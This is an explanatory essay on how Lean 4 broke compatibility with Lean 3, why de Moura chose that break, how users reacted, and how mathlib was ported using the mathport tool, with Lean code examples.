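# Lean 4's Break with Lean 3 and the Port of mathlib

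## What is Lean, and what stopped working in Lean 4?

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that fully checks the definitions and proofs people write in it. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, started it in 2013. Its best-known product is mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics that its users have written and managed since 2017. In April 2018, de Moura announced that the next version, Lean 4, would not run code written for Lean 3. Mathlib was small then, but by the time Lean 4 was usable, mathlib held hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean 3 code. Its users did not finish moving it to Lean 4 until July 2023.

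Before Lean, de Moura had written Z3, a solver that takes a set of logical constraints and either finds values that satisfy them or reports that none exist. Z3 is fully automatic, which was also its weakness. In a podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* (2026), de Moura recalled users who knew why a property held and could not understand why Z3 failed to prove it. They had almost no way to give Z3 their reasoning, whereas in Lean the user can supply the argument in as much detail as needed.

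### From source text to a checked proof

Lean treats a proposition as a type, and a proof of that proposition as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "natural number". Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the object has the claimed type.

A very small theorem shows the machinery. It comes, with other letters, from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the Lean 3 textbook, and states that if r holds and s holds, then "r and s and r" holds:

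```
theorem test (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r :=
begin
  apply and.intro,
  exact hr,
  apply and.intro,
  exact hs,
  exact hr
end
```

In the first line, r and s are propositions, hr is a proof of r, hs is a proof of s, and the theorem's statement follows the last colon. The five commands between `begin` and `end` are tactics, each of which carries out one or more proof steps. The proof starts with a single goal, r ∧ (s ∧ r). The rule `and.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both, so applying it leaves two smaller goals, r and s ∧ r. The line `exact hr` closes the first. The second `apply and.intro` splits s ∧ r in the same way, and the last two lines close the two remaining goals.

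The author has left something out. The rule `and.intro` needs to know which two propositions it is joining, and nobody wrote them down. Filling such gaps is the job of the elaborator, the part of Lean that turns source text into fully explicit terms. Here it reads the missing propositions off the goal. Tactics and elaborator together produce a proof term:

```
λ (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s),
  @and.intro r (s ∧ r) hr (@and.intro s r hs hr)
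```

The @ sign means that every argument is written out. Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small part that checks finished proofs. The kernel starts with the inner expression, which proves s ∧ r because hs proves s and hr proves r. Combined with hr again, this proves r ∧ (s ∧ r), the type the theorem claimed, so the kernel accepts the term.

The kernel checks only the terms that tactics build. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects that term, so bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, according to Lean's reference manual. Trust in a proof therefore depends on the kernel. In the Peterman Post interview, de Moura put a fast version at around 5,000 lines, small enough that other people have written their own.

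The term also doesn't show how the author produced it. The same textbook chapter also proves `test` with two tactics instead of five, which yields exactly the same term. Authors write their proofs as source text in .lean files, and Lean stores the compiled results in .olean files. The change to Lean 4 affected the two kinds of file very differently.

### The versions, and an earlier break

Lean's reference manual dates the first official release, Lean 0.1, to June 16, 2014. In *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, de Moura told Gigante (2026) that the first major version was a prototype for learning the basics of type theory. Lean 2 followed in 2015 and had perhaps thirty users. Lean 3 came out in early 2017. Its main novelty was that users could write tactics in Lean itself, as metaprograms (code that extends Lean). After version 3.4, in April 2018, de Moura's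 team put Lean 3 into maintenance, and de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, worked on Lean 4. Lean 4 could compile itself by the end of 2020 and had its first milestone release in January 2021.

Lean 3 had already broken with Lean 2. Mario Carneiro, a founder of mathlib, explains in *Porting Mathlib*, the slides of a 2021 talk, that the developers of Lean 3 cut the elaborator back sharply because the old one backtracked so much that it gave bad error messages and made scripts unreliable. A Lean 2 file would typically fail on every other lemma in Lean 3. The Lean 2 library, written by Jeremy Avigad, Floris van Doorn, Rob Lewis and others, ran to about 40,000 lines. Its successors were written from scratch.

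The new library, mathlib, began with code from Lean's core library, much of which the developers moved out of the system's own repository in the summer of 2017, according to *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020). Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, both at Carnegie Mellon University, led it at first. They and the other contributors wrote mathlib by hand, using the Lean 2 library as a loose model, and within a year everything in the old library had a counterpart in the new one. The 2017 break therefore made old scripts unusable, but little mathematics was lost in the end, and a few people could repair the damage by hand.

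### What changed in Lean 4

Lean 4 is a new implementation written in Lean, whereas Lean 3 was written in C++. The changes range from the surface of the language down to the kernel, and the deeper changes are harder to undo.

**Syntax.** A lambda expression is a function written without a name. The function that adds one to its argument looks like this in the two versions:

```
λ x, x + 1          -- Lean 3
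fun x => x + 1      -- Lean 4
```

Lean 4 still accepts the symbol λ in place of `fun`, but it does not accept the comma. The official list of changes from Lean gives the reason: Lean 3 used commas for too many things, so that in a list of functions one comma might separate two functions and the next might sit inside one. Tactic blocks changed as well. The Lean 4 edition of Lean's *Tactics* has the same five steps for `test`, now with `by` at the front and line breaks where the commas were:

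```
theorem test (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hr
  apply And.intro
  exact hs
  exact hr
```

These differences are superficial. Lean 4 lets users define new notation so freely that de Moura and Ullrich (2021), in *Lean 4*, present `begin … end` blocks, including stray commas, as something any user could add back.

Lean 4 spells many names differently. The rule `and.intro` is now `And.intro`. Type names start with a capital letter and have no underscores between words, so `nat` is now `Nat`. Classes lost the prefix "has", so `has_add` is now `Add`. Lean 4 doesn't recognize a name that is off by even one letter, and a Lean 3 proof consists mostly of names. Search-and-replace can't fix them all, because the new spelling depends on what the name refers to. In Carneiro's sample translations, the structure `div_inv_monoid` becomes `DivInvMonoid`, but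 the theorem `le_succ_of_le` keeps its underscores.

Even after a program has corrected all the spelling, Lean 4's elaborator must still work out what the text leaves implicit. Carneiro describes Lean 4 as "sometimes stronger, sometimes weaker" at this. It is stronger, for instance, at supplying arguments that Lean 3 users had to handle manually with @ signs and underscores. But the two versions use different strategies to work out the missing arguments of recursors, the induction principles that Lean generates for each datatype, and most direct uses of the recursor for natural numbers fail in Lean 4. Arithmetic operators also changed. Lean 3 required both sides of a multiplication to have the same type, which is awkward for matrices of different shapes. Lean 4 allows the two sides and the result to have three different types, so the elaborator has more to work out for the same line.

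**Type class search.** When a mathematician writes x + y for two real numbers, Lean must look up whether and how real numbers can be added. Mathlib stores such facts as instances of type classes, and Lean searches through them. For example, it may have an instance showing that a type is a commutative monoid (a set with an associative and commutative operation and a neutral element) and need one showing that the type is a semigroup, which requires only associativity. It can get there through either monoids or commutative semigroups, and these two routes form a diamond when drawn. Lean 3 did not record what it had already tried, so a failing search followed every route, and a stack of n diamonds has 2ⁿ routes. If the instances formed a cycle, the search never ended. The mathlib Community counted 4,256 instances among 386 classes in 2020 and reported searches of hundreds of thousands of steps.

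*Tabled Typeclass Resolution* (Selsam, Ullrich and de Moura, 2020) describes the Lean 4 procedure, which keeps a table of the questions it has encountered and the answers it has found. It therefore doesn't repeat work when two search paths lead to the same question, and it no longer gets stuck in cycles. This was a clear improvement, and mathlib was a large part of the reason for it. But mathlib's contributors had arranged their instances around the old search, and the new one was not guaranteed to find the same answers in the same order.

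Much the same is true of `simp`, the tactic that simplifies a goal using lemmas that users have marked for it. In an artificial benchmark with about 3,000 lemmas, de Moura and Ullrich measured 26.9 seconds in Lean 3 and 1.15 seconds in Lean 4, thanks to a better index. But Carneiro's list of open problems includes proofs where `simp` worked in Lean 3 but not in Lean 4.

**Metaprogramming.** Mathlib's own tactics stopped working in Lean 4. Mathlib contains code that proves nothing by itself: tactics that solve equations in rings or systems of linear inequalities, and checkers that catch common mistakes in people's contributions. In *Lean 4*, de Moura (2022) counted more than 40,000 lines of such code by July 2022, about 5 per cent of the library.

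In Lean 3 such code carried the keyword `meta`, and Lean 4 dropped the keyword. That alone would stop every one of these definitions at its first word, though a find-and-replace could deal with it. The real obstacle lay in what the code called. A Lean 3 tactic is a program that asks the system for the current goal, takes expressions apart and builds new ones, and in Lean 3 those expressions were C++ objects that Lean code could reach only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4 they are ordinary Lean data, with new types and new functions for handling them, and many tactics are macros, rules that rewrite one piece of syntax into another. Even a tactic that does nothing except call the existing tactic `assumption` under another name has to be written anew:

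```
-- Lean 3
meta def close_goal : tactic unit := tactic.assumption

-- Lean 4
macro "close_goal" : tactic => `(tactic| assumption)
```

This is why none of mathlib's tactic code could run unchanged, however little the logic changed. The kernel's rules govern the terms that a tactic produces, not whether the tactic itself will run. Carneiro and the others building the translation tool mathport did not plan to translate this code, so people would have to rewrite it.

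A proof that called one of mathlib's tactics also could not run in Lean 4 until someone had rewritten that tactic, even if the rest of the proof was correct.

### What happened to the kernel

On April 17, 2018, de Moura assured users in the forum thread *Lean 3.4* (Massot, Ullrich and colleagues, 2018) that Lean 4 would still be based on dependent type theory, the logic in which types can depend on values. He wrote, "The only significant change to the kernel is support for nested inductive datatypes." An inductive datatype is defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested when those values sit inside another structure, as in a tree whose every node holds a list of trees. Lean 3 translated nested definitions into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel.

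Three years later Carneiro had a longer list:

- nested inductive types, and also mutual ones, where two types refer to each other;
- numbers and strings as built-in values, with fast arithmetic on large numbers;
- opaque definitions, whose contents the kernel never looks into;
- a different treatment of "macros", which in Lean 3 were a kind of abbreviation inside terms;
- a way to accept the result of running compiled code as a fact.

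In 2022 de Moura presented another addition, which concerns definitional equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the kernel accepts them as equal by computation alone. The Lean 4 kernel, unlike the Lean 3 kernel, accepts without proof that taking an ordered pair apart and putting it back together gives a result equal to the original.

The 2018 sentence was too short, but it was a forecast from the first months of the project, and it seems fair to judge it by its practical point, that users would not be learning a new logic. That point held up well. De Moura and Ullrich note that the fast arithmetic affects only performance. The last item on Carneiro's list is the most open to objection, since a proof that uses it depends on the compiler being right as well as the kernel, but no Lean 3 proof could have used it. Nearly all the changes let the kernel accept more than before, and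 Carneiro calls the Lean 4 kernel "(mostly) an extension" of the old one.

Carneiro and colleagues tested directly whether Lean 4 could recheck Lean 3's proof terms. They ran Lean 3 over mathlib, collected the elaborated terms and gave them to the Lean 4 kernel. By July 2021 they had put the entire library through, about 600,000 lines, which showed that Lean 4 could recheck the old terms. However, the method was very sensitive to whether Lean 4 unfolded definitions in the same order as Lean 3 when checking if two expressions were definitionally equal.

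Lean 4 could not run mathlib's old source files. Their commas and names caused errors, and a corrected file might still fail in the elaborator or because Lean 4 lacked a tactic it used. New Lean 4 files could import the rechecked terms and build on them, but those terms could not replace the source text that mathlib's contributors read and edit. For example, the term for `test` does not show whether its author wrote five tactics or two.

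## Why did de Moura drop compatibility, and how did users react?

De Moura announced the break in the release notes for Lean 3.4. On April 17, 2018, Simon Hudon, a mathlib contributor, copied the passage into the forum thread *Lean 3.4*. In it, the developers said they were now working on Lean 4 in a private repository and would publish the code when it was ready. They added, "Users should not expect Lean 4 will be backward compatible with Lean 3."

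Hudon guessed that de Moura wanted to keep requests out of his mailbox. "Yes. I want to work in peace," de Moura replied. He added that Lean 4 would break with Lean 3, as Lean 3 had broken with Lean 2. When Patrick Massot, a mathematician, pointed out that Lean's website still described the project as collaborative, de Moura said he would remove the word. He said he had tried developing Lean in the open but it did not work for him, and anyone who preferred another way was free to fork Lean (copy the code and develop it separately). Z3 had been easier, he said, because its users were programmers building tools on a mature system, and he had "never felt harassed" by them.

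The developers wrote in the README of Lean's repository that from then on they would fix only major bugs in Lean 3, such as those affecting soundness.

The separate decision to keep the work private made the loss of compatibility harder for users, who could not look up what would break. In March, Jakob von Raumer had asked for a list, but Ullrich could name only a few likely candidates, parts that he and de Moura meant to rewrite and did not want to maintain in the meantime.

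### Why the developers started again

De Moura gave few technical reasons in the 2018 thread. That October, in *Lean4*, Ullrich (2018) traced the rewrite to users' repeated requests. Lean 3 had let users write their own tactics and call Lean's simplifier from them. They soon wanted to write their own simplifier, or at least change the existing one, and to add new commands that reused parts of Lean's grammar. The code for all this was in C++, so users working in Lean couldn't change it and had to ask the developers. Ullrich saw only one way forward that "would not end in us being drowned by customization requests". He and de Moura would rewrite these parts in Lean, where users could change them themselves.

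In slides for a talk to mathematicians, *Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language*, de Moura (2022) recounted how one rewrite led to another. The elaborator needed an overhaul, and the developers reasoned that if they were going to rewrite the front end (the parser and elaborator), they should do it in Lean. They first needed a capable Lean compiler, because Lean 3 interpreted its programs and ran them slowly.

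A new elaborator could in principle have copied the old one's behaviour, but de Moura and Ullrich didn't want it to. The Lean 3 elaborator worked through a function's arguments strictly from left to right, so it had trouble with an argument that depended on the type of a later one. Ullrich explained that since they had to rewrite the elaborator anyway, they wanted the new one to postpone such arguments. De Moura told Gigante that they also decided to fix things in the syntax and semantics. So the rewrite itself forced part of the break, above all for metaprograms, but they chose the other changes, including the new rules for commas and capital letters.

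The developers seem to have expected the optional changes to make little work for users. In a talk in January 2019, Ullrich called the syntax changes "mostly superficial, automatable" and the elaborator changes "probably not too drastic". His guess about the elaborator looks too optimistic, given how many corrected files still failed in the Lean 4 elaborator.

The team's small size also mattered. De Moura told Gigante that at Microsoft he had no resources and was working alone, and that making Lean extensible was a trick to let users build what he could not. He and Ullrich needed three years to get Lean 4 to compile itself, and supporting old Lean 3 code would have taken time from the same two people. Asked in Building Better Systems' *Combining the Worlds of Automated and Interactive Theorem Proving In Lean* how confident he had been about throwing Lean 3 out, de Moura answered that the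 new system was far harder to build than they had expected. But he was used to starting over. He described his earlier solvers as a series of attempts, each better than the last, and the first Lean as unusable.

Finally, de Moura had never promised stability. In *Why is lean major version changing rapidly?* (Julin S, 2022), Johan Commelin, a mathematician and mathlib contributor, told a newcomer alarmed by Lean's changing versions that the early ones were research projects and nobody had offered long-term support. That is a good answer to the charge that de Moura broke his word, but whether the break was a good idea depends mostly on how much work it would destroy.

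### Was mathlib small enough to rewrite?

Eight years after he and Ullrich started Lean 4, de Moura told Gigante that mathlib had only 40,000 lines when they began, and "It wasn't hard to imagine rewriting it from scratch in the worst case." His 2022 slides give a similar figure, about 45,000 lines. He did not mention the library's size in the 2018 thread, so it is hard to know how much it influenced him then. But the reasoning was sound for a library of that size, because mathlib's first contributors had replaced the Lean 2 library, which was about as long, by hand within a year.

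The trouble was that mathlib kept growing. In May 2020, *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) reported that it had grown by 25 per cent in five months. By June 2023, just before the port ended, *Formalizing Norm Extensions and Applications to Number Theory* (2023) reported over a million lines from almost 300 contributors.

| Date | Lines in mathlib | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,000 or 45,000 | Gigante; de Moura |
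| December 2019 | 140,000, without blank lines and comments | The mathlib Community |
| May 2020 | over 170,000, without blank lines and comments | *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* |
| January 2021 | 450,000 | Carneiro |
| July 2021 | 600,000 | Carneiro |
| July 2022 | almost 1,000,000 | de Moura |
| June 2023 | over 1,000,000 | *Formalizing Norm Extensions and Applications to Number Theory* |

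Part of the jump between May 2020 and January 2021 may come from different counting methods. Over the whole period, the library grew about 25-fold, or 22-fold if measured from the higher starting figure.

A rough estimate from the time shows what this did to the worst case. In *mathlib* (Lau, 2021), a forum thread from January 2021, Daniel Selsam, who had worked on Lean 4's type class search, supposed that mathlib held 50,000 theorems and that 100 people would port them by hand in 40-hour weeks. If each theorem took X minutes, the port would last

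500 × X / (60 × 40) weeks,

which is about two weeks for X = 10. He left out the time needed to rewrite the tactics first. Commelin objected that people couldn't all work at once, because a file that builds on three others has to wait for them. Nor did he believe in 100 volunteers. Ten people for 20 weeks seemed more likely to him, and he himself did not have 20 weeks.

Both versions come to about 200 weeks of one person's work. The same calculation gives about 18 weeks for the 40,000 lines of 2018 and almost nine years for a million lines. It assumes ten minutes per theorem, and Selsam warned that the real time would vary a lot. Even so, a job that a few people could have finished in a summer now needed either many people or a lot of automation.

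De Moura could have foreseen some of this. The mathlib Community put the library at 15,000 lines in the summer of 2017, so it had already more than doubled by the time he counted 40,000. It was bound to be much bigger after the three years his plan took. But this growth was also a reason to break compatibility early, because if Lean needed an incompatible redesign at all, the switch would never again take as little work as in 2018.

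De Moura seems to have seen the danger soon afterwards. In the 2022 thread, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and one of Lean's most active promoters, recalled that de Moura had warned him around 2019 that it was too early to build a large mathematical library in Lean. Buzzard had replied that "we were having too much fun to stop now".

### How users took the news

Nobody in the 2018 thread asked de Moura to change his mind. Massot admitted to some "curiosity frustration" about the closed repository but was otherwise happy to leave him alone. Buzzard, who was thinking of writing his undergraduate course materials in Lean 3.4, thanked de Moura for being clear. He was formalizing schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, and said he would have learned a great deal even if none of that work carried over to Lean 4. He thought the real problem was getting mathematicians to try proof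 assistants at all, not compatibility, since they still didn't use Coq, which had been around for decades.

Sean Leather was less comfortable. He thanked de Moura for a system he had found faster and more pleasant than four others he had tried, but regretted that development would happen in private and hoped the migration would not be "as painful as the previous one". He had seen no obvious public harassment of de Moura, and had reread his own emails and comments to check that he had not contributed to any.

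The first sharp criticism came from outside the thread. In September 2018 Thomas Hales, a mathematician with long experience of proof assistants, published a review of Lean complaining that Lean 3 had broken the Lean 2 libraries and that some remained unported. Carneiro disagreed in *Hales' review of Lean* (Buzzard, 2018). He said that contributors had "morally" ported the old libraries, and that they had started afresh more because of new management and design decisions than because of Lean's incompatibility. In the same discussion, Edward Ayers said it was an advantage that Lean did not have to be backward compatible. He found the source code of Isabelle, a much older system, "an intimidating sprawl".

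Contributors had difficulty deciding what to work on. On December 27, 2019, Kudryashov (2019), in *What do we know about Lean 4?*, asked whether most of mathlib's tactics would need rewriting, what would happen to theorems and definitions, and how the port would be organized. He wanted to avoid spending too much time on parts that others would later rewrite from scratch. Massot replied that all of mathlib's tactic code would need changing, but that nobody knew yet whether a program could translate at least part of the Lean 3 code, and the community could not plan the port until they did. He wrote that documentation was the safest thing to work on. He also argued that work in Lean 3 was worthwhile whether or not it survived, since the developers had used the experience of mathlib to design the new type class search.

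This was true, but it reassured the project more than it reassured individuals deciding how to spend a month. Some people stayed away. *Questions on proof assistants* (Boom, 2020) quotes a May 2020 message in which Timothy Chow gave Lean's instability as his main reason for not having taken it up. Chow expected Lean 4 to answer some of Hales's criticisms but to break existing libraries, which he considered one of Lean's best features. Hendrik Boom hoped for mechanical conversion and asked whether the versions were "really *that* incompatible".

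The programming-challenge site Codewars was considering whether to support Lean. In *Adding Lean support to Codewars* (Leung, 2020), Commelin recommended Lean 3, which he thought would be good for at least another two years, and Massot suggested treating Lean 4 as a different language. Codewars did postpone Lean support, but because its servers were too slow, not because of Lean 4.

In December 2020, a newcomer asked about compatibility in *A question about LEAN* (Zhu, 2020), and Carneiro replied that if anything Lean 4 had become "even less backwards compatible". Massot insisted that the point had always been extremely clear and that "nobody was taken by surprise". Only 73 people had contributed to mathlib by the end of 2019, against almost 300 in June 2023, so most contributors joined well after the announcement, which partly supports his claim. However, newcomers' questions suggest that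 not all of them had read it.

In October 2022, with the port under way, people were still asking what they would gain from the work. In *Benefits of Lean 4* (Fourie, 2022), Buzzard conceded that evidence was mounting that Lean 3 was good enough for mathematics, "but basically we're greedy". Other users listed faster tactics and more flexible notation as benefits. Alex Best added that the original developers were maintaining Lean 4, so bug reports were more likely to get expert attention. De Moura had created this advantage by leaving Lean 3.

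### The community fork

Lean 3 still needed maintenance in the meantime. The official developers issued their last patch release, 3.4.2, in January 2019. On February 10, Carneiro opened a discussion, *Lean Community Fork* (2019), about taking up de Moura's invitation. The community had considered a fork the year before but rejected it because keeping up with de Moura's changes would have been too hard. De Moura was no longer changing Lean 3, and Carneiro called it "essentially abandoned".

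Carneiro's case for a fork rested on small frustrations. Some basic definitions were in the core library that came with Lean, so mathlib's contributors could not change them. Carneiro had almost finished merging two competing definitions of a field when de Moura stopped accepting changes, so he quietly dropped the work. Users who hit a bug had to find a workaround or were told "sorry, you're out of luck". Carneiro did not want the fork to rival Lean 4. He proposed mostly bug fixes and hooks that would let Lean code reach more of the system, and he expected the community to leave both Lean 3 and the fork once it was comfortable with Lean 4.

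Massot was not persuaded. He saw more inconvenience than benefit and wanted the effort to go into mathematics. He also worried about offending de Moura, whose happiness he thought mattered more to Lean's future than a few locked definitions. Rob Lewis, another mathlib contributor, agreed that nothing on offer was "worth the cost of forking". He had enjoyed the recent stability and predicted that contributors would be unable to resist fixing small annoyances in the core library, after which mathlib would no longer run on the official version. Carneiro replied that there was little difference between stable and abandoned. He added that de Moura had made it clear he did not want to deal with users' problems, and that a fork was the easiest way to respect that.

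No one reported that the worry about de Moura came true. When Hudon published the first build in April 2019, he said that Ullrich seemed relieved that the community would handle the bugs. Lewis's worry was better founded. By January 2021 the fork had reached version 3.24, and Lewis recalled in the *mathlib* thread that updating the library to each new release could be painful.

Mathlib moved to the fork in early 2020. The fork's releases, which continued to version 3.51.1, at first carried a "c" for "community" to distinguish them from Microsoft's. In later slides, Lean's developers listed the community as maintainers of "the official release (Lean 3)". The fork therefore addressed the complaint that Lean 3 was abandoned, and it gave the community a version they could modify to prepare for the port. It also made Lean 3 comfortable to keep using. Most of mathlib's growth towards a million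 lines took place on the fork, which increased the amount of code that would have to be ported.

### Would Lean split as Python did?

Python 3, released in 2008, could not run much of the code written for Python 2, and many projects stayed on the old version or supported both for years. De Moura told Gigante that people had predicted the same for Lean but had underestimated the power of its community.

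Users' comments at the time were milder. In the January 2021 thread, Eric Wieser mentioned Python as a source of porting methods. He could imagine a full port only if contributors froze the Lean 3 library, translated it automatically, as Python's 2to3 tool did, or found a way to run the same source in both versions, as many Python projects had. A year later Lacker (2022), in *mathlib / lean3 / lean4 status?*, asked about "the Lean 3 / Lean 4 split" and whether there was any consensus that mathlib would migrate. Lacker had been away for a while, and Anne Baanen replied that a lot of porting work was already going on.

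Selsam feared a lasting split caused by what he called a "bad Nash-equilibrium", where nobody gains by changing course alone, even though everyone would be better off if all changed together. A contributor who moved to Lean 4 early would lose access to most of the library, so each might wait for the others. He suggested that the community freeze the Lean 3 library and port everything before resuming normal work. Carneiro thought the port would take far too long for that. He expected people to start writing new material in Lean 4 once enough of the library had been ported, and contributions to the Lean 3 version to dwindle after that. Wieser feared that the Lean 3 library would grow faster than people could port it, and Gabriel Ebner was not sure the community could manage two repositories.

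Two differences from Python favoured Carneiro's view. Lean had one large library in one repository, whereas Python's packages belonged to thousands of separate maintainers, each of whom could put off the change. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) also draws this contrast between Lean and Coq, whose developers provide upgrade paths but whose many projects must each decide when to support a new version. The second difference was that Python's core developers supported Python 2 until 2020, while Lean's had stopped work on Lean 3 before Lean 4 existed, and Lean 3 was maintained largely by people who planned to leave it.

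Projects built on mathlib had to wait for its port before moving to Lean 4. *Formalizing Norm Extensions and Applications to Number Theory* still used Lean 3 in June 2023 because contributors had not yet ported most of the mathematics it relied on.

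## How was mathlib moved to Lean 4?

In July 2021, mathlib's contributors were still working out how to move the library. Carneiro compared five strategies in his talk that month. Each had a flaw that ruled out using it alone, so he and his collaborators combined three of them.

### Why no single strategy was enough

Translating proof terms had progressed furthest, since the Lean 4 kernel had already rechecked the whole library. But this produced .olean files, not source text. It also lost much that users need but the kernel doesn't, such as notation and the attributes that mark lemmas for `simp`. Lean 4 has its own natural numbers, with fast arithmetic, and mathlib's theorems had to use those rather than a second copy brought over from Lean 3. The tool therefore had to replace built-in definitions from Lean 3 with their Lean 4 counterparts. An old proof term may depend on how a definition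 computes, so a replacement was safe only if the two definitions were definitionally equal, and some replacements that mathlib needed did not meet this condition.

A program could instead have tried to rebuild source text from Lean 3's compiled files. These contain notation and attributes, since other files import them from there. Tactics also tend to produce recognizable proof terms, so the program could guess which tactic had produced a term, but this is hard because different tactic proofs can produce the same term, as with the theorem `test`. The compiled files also omit local notation and the division of a file into sections, and they mix lemmas that people wrote with ones that Lean generated.

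Reading the source text directly would avoid these losses. Lean 4 is good at defining new syntax, so Carneiro considered writing a Lean 3 parser in it, which might even have allowed Lean 3 passages inside a Lean 4 file. But, as he put it, "to parse lean 3 you have to be lean 3". Lean 3 ran each command as soon as it had parsed it, and a command could change the grammar for the rest of the file. The parser could also run arbitrary Lean programs, including ones that did input and output. A Lean 4 program would have had to imitate all of this.

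The solution was to let Lean 3 do the parsing. Jason Rute, who had written software to extract proofs from Lean 3, suggested in Lau's thread that someone modify its parser to output what it had read. The result is a syntax tree, a record of how the parser divided up the text, which preserves the tactic blocks, sections and local notation. By July 2021 Carneiro's group had made the change in a fork of Lean 3. A program could then turn each tree into Lean 4 syntax, but the new text would still fail wherever Lean 4's elaborator or `simp` behaved differently, or a tactic was missing.

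Rewriting mathlib by hand would have given the best results, but the library was too big and received about ten pull requests (proposed changes) a day. The community could have stopped all other work until the port was done, but Carneiro pointed out that porting and writing new mathematics take different skills. Theorems could easily have been lost if contributors had frozen the library part by part or kept two versions synchronized.

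He and his collaborators decided to write the tactics and the most basic files by hand, in a new repository called mathlib4. They built a tool called mathport for the rest. Its binport component translated the proof terms, and its synport component translated the syntax trees into drafts for people to repair.

### How mathport worked

Selsam wrote most of binport and Carneiro most of synport, with fixes from Gabriel Ebner and others. Microsoft Research funded the project. According to the Lean community's *Update on mathport (Dec 2021)* (2021), a full run on mathlib3 took about 3.5 hours and 32 GB of memory, so the developers ran it automatically and published the results for others to download. A run had four main steps:

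1. The modified Lean 3 recompiled mathlib3 and wrote out extra files with the elaborated declarations and syntax trees.
2. For each definition or theorem, binport looked for a counterpart in mathlib4. If it found one that was definitionally equal, it used that. Otherwise it made a translated copy and added the sign × to the name.
3. Binport checked the translated terms with the Lean 4 kernel and stored them in .olean files, which Lean 4 users could import.
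4. Synport translated the syntax trees into draft .lean files, using binport's results to choose names.

Mathport could work out most new names from the rules for capital letters. Where the rules gave the wrong answer, contributors recorded an alignment, for example:

```
#align has_add Add
```

Each new alignment or hand-written file in mathlib4 therefore changed the output of the next run. The copies marked × showed where the two libraries differed. Some differences came from mistakes in mathlib4 that contributors could fix. Others came from deliberate improvements, such as a better way to define structures with several parents, and contributors left these for later.

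On October 21, 2022, just as people were starting on the drafts, the developers made the published .olean files follow users' alignments even where the types no longer matched, according to mathport's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. This left many of the translated theorems broken or replaced by stubs. The developers lost the fully checked copy of mathlib that binport had produced, but the change probably suited the work ahead, because contributors now needed drafts with the right names. The Lean 4 kernel would check every proof again once they had repaired it.

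### A proof in both languages

One of Carneiro's sample translations shows what the tool could do. The theorem `lt_or_ge` states that for any natural numbers m and n, either m < n or n ≤ m. With other letters than his, the Lean 3 version is:

```
protected lemma lt_or_ge : ∀ (m n : ℕ), m < n ∨ n ≤ m
| m 0     := or.inr (zero_le m)
| m (n+1) :=
  match lt_or_ge m n with
  | or.inl hlt := or.inl (le_succ_of_le hlt)
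  | or.inr hle :=
    match nat.eq_or_lt_of_le hle with
    | or.inl e := or.inl (e ▸ lt_succ_self n)
    | or.inr e := or.inr e
    end
  end
```

Here `or.inl` marks a proof of the left alternative and `or.inr` a proof of the right one. If the second number is 0, the right alternative holds, because 0 ≤ m. If it is n + 1, the proof first applies the theorem to m and n. If m < n, then m < n + 1. If n ≤ m, then either n = m, and so m < n + 1, or n < m, and so n + 1 ≤ m.

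In the last case, the proof uses `e`, a proof of n < m, where it needs a proof of n + 1 ≤ m. The kernel accepts it because Lean defines n < m as n + 1 ≤ m, so the two statements are definitionally equal. If Lean 4 had defined < differently, the kernel could have rejected this old term.

The Lean 4 version is:

```
protected theorem lt_or_ge : (m n : ℕ) → m < n ∨ n ≤ m
  | m, 0 => Or.inr (zero_le m)
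  | m, n + 1 =>
    match lt_or_ge m n with
    | Or.inl hlt => Or.inl (le_succ_of_le hlt)
    | Or.inr hle =>
      match nat.eq_or_lt_of_le hle with   -- name still in Lean 3 spelling
      | Or.inl e => Or.inl (e ▸ lt_succ_self n)
      | Or.inr e => Or.inr e
```

Nearly every line has changed, but only in ways a program can handle. `lemma` has become `theorem`, the cases use commas and `=>`, `or` is now capitalized, and both `end`s are gone. A person only has to fix `nat.eq_or_lt_of_le`, which should begin with `Nat`. This problem never fully went away. In September 2023, Stoll (2023) reported in *mathport experience* that Mathport had still missed some names beginning with `nat`. It had also changed `mul` to `hMul` in theorem names, apparently because Lean 4 uses `hMul` for its more general multiplication.

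`lt_or_ge` is an easy case because it contains no tactics. Another of Carneiro's samples uses `induction`, whose syntax changed in Lean 4. The translation uses `induction'` instead, which stays close to the Lean 3 syntax, so people didn't have to restructure each proof. Some tactics had no such substitute. In *Freeze of mathlib3* (Kudryashov, 2023), Calvin Lee described a proof that used `conv`, a tactic for rewriting a chosen part of an expression. In Lean 3, its `for` command rewrote the matching parts and then returned to the whole expression. The nearest Lean 4 command, `pattern`, stayed inside the part it had found, so the next step acted on that part instead of the whole expression. Kyle Miller suggested putting one `conv` block inside another, which solved the problem but could not have been worked out from the syntax alone.

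### Why not use both versions at once?

Since Lean 4 could import binport's files, mathlib could in principle have kept its old files in Lean 3 and added new ones in Lean 4. Ebner defended this hybrid as a temporary arrangement in January 2021. By December, the Lean community had largely rejected it as complicated and fragile.

The main obstacle was that Lean 4 files could import translated Lean 3 files, but Lean 3 files could not import anything written in Lean 4. Contributors would therefore have had to port mathlib from the top down, starting with files that no other file imported and ending with the basic files on which everything else depends. Rob Lewis could not see how a full port could work that way. He also feared that newcomers would struggle to understand a "Frankenstein" library, which would be a serious problem for a project that depended on volunteers.

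Working from the bottom up avoided the mixture, though each file then had to wait for everything it imported, as Commelin had warned.

### Preparing for the port

In December 2021 the drafts were, in the update's words, "horribly broken", and readers would have been lucky to find one file that compiled. The update advised against cleaning up files yet, because each improvement to mathport would save people from making the same repair in many places. Three months later, Ebner reported in *porting progress* (Paulino 2022) that almost all the drafts still had errors in their definitions. He expected far fewer once someone ported `to_additive`, a metaprogram that takes a theorem about multiplication and generates the matching theorem about addition. Edward Ayers had most of that code working by April.

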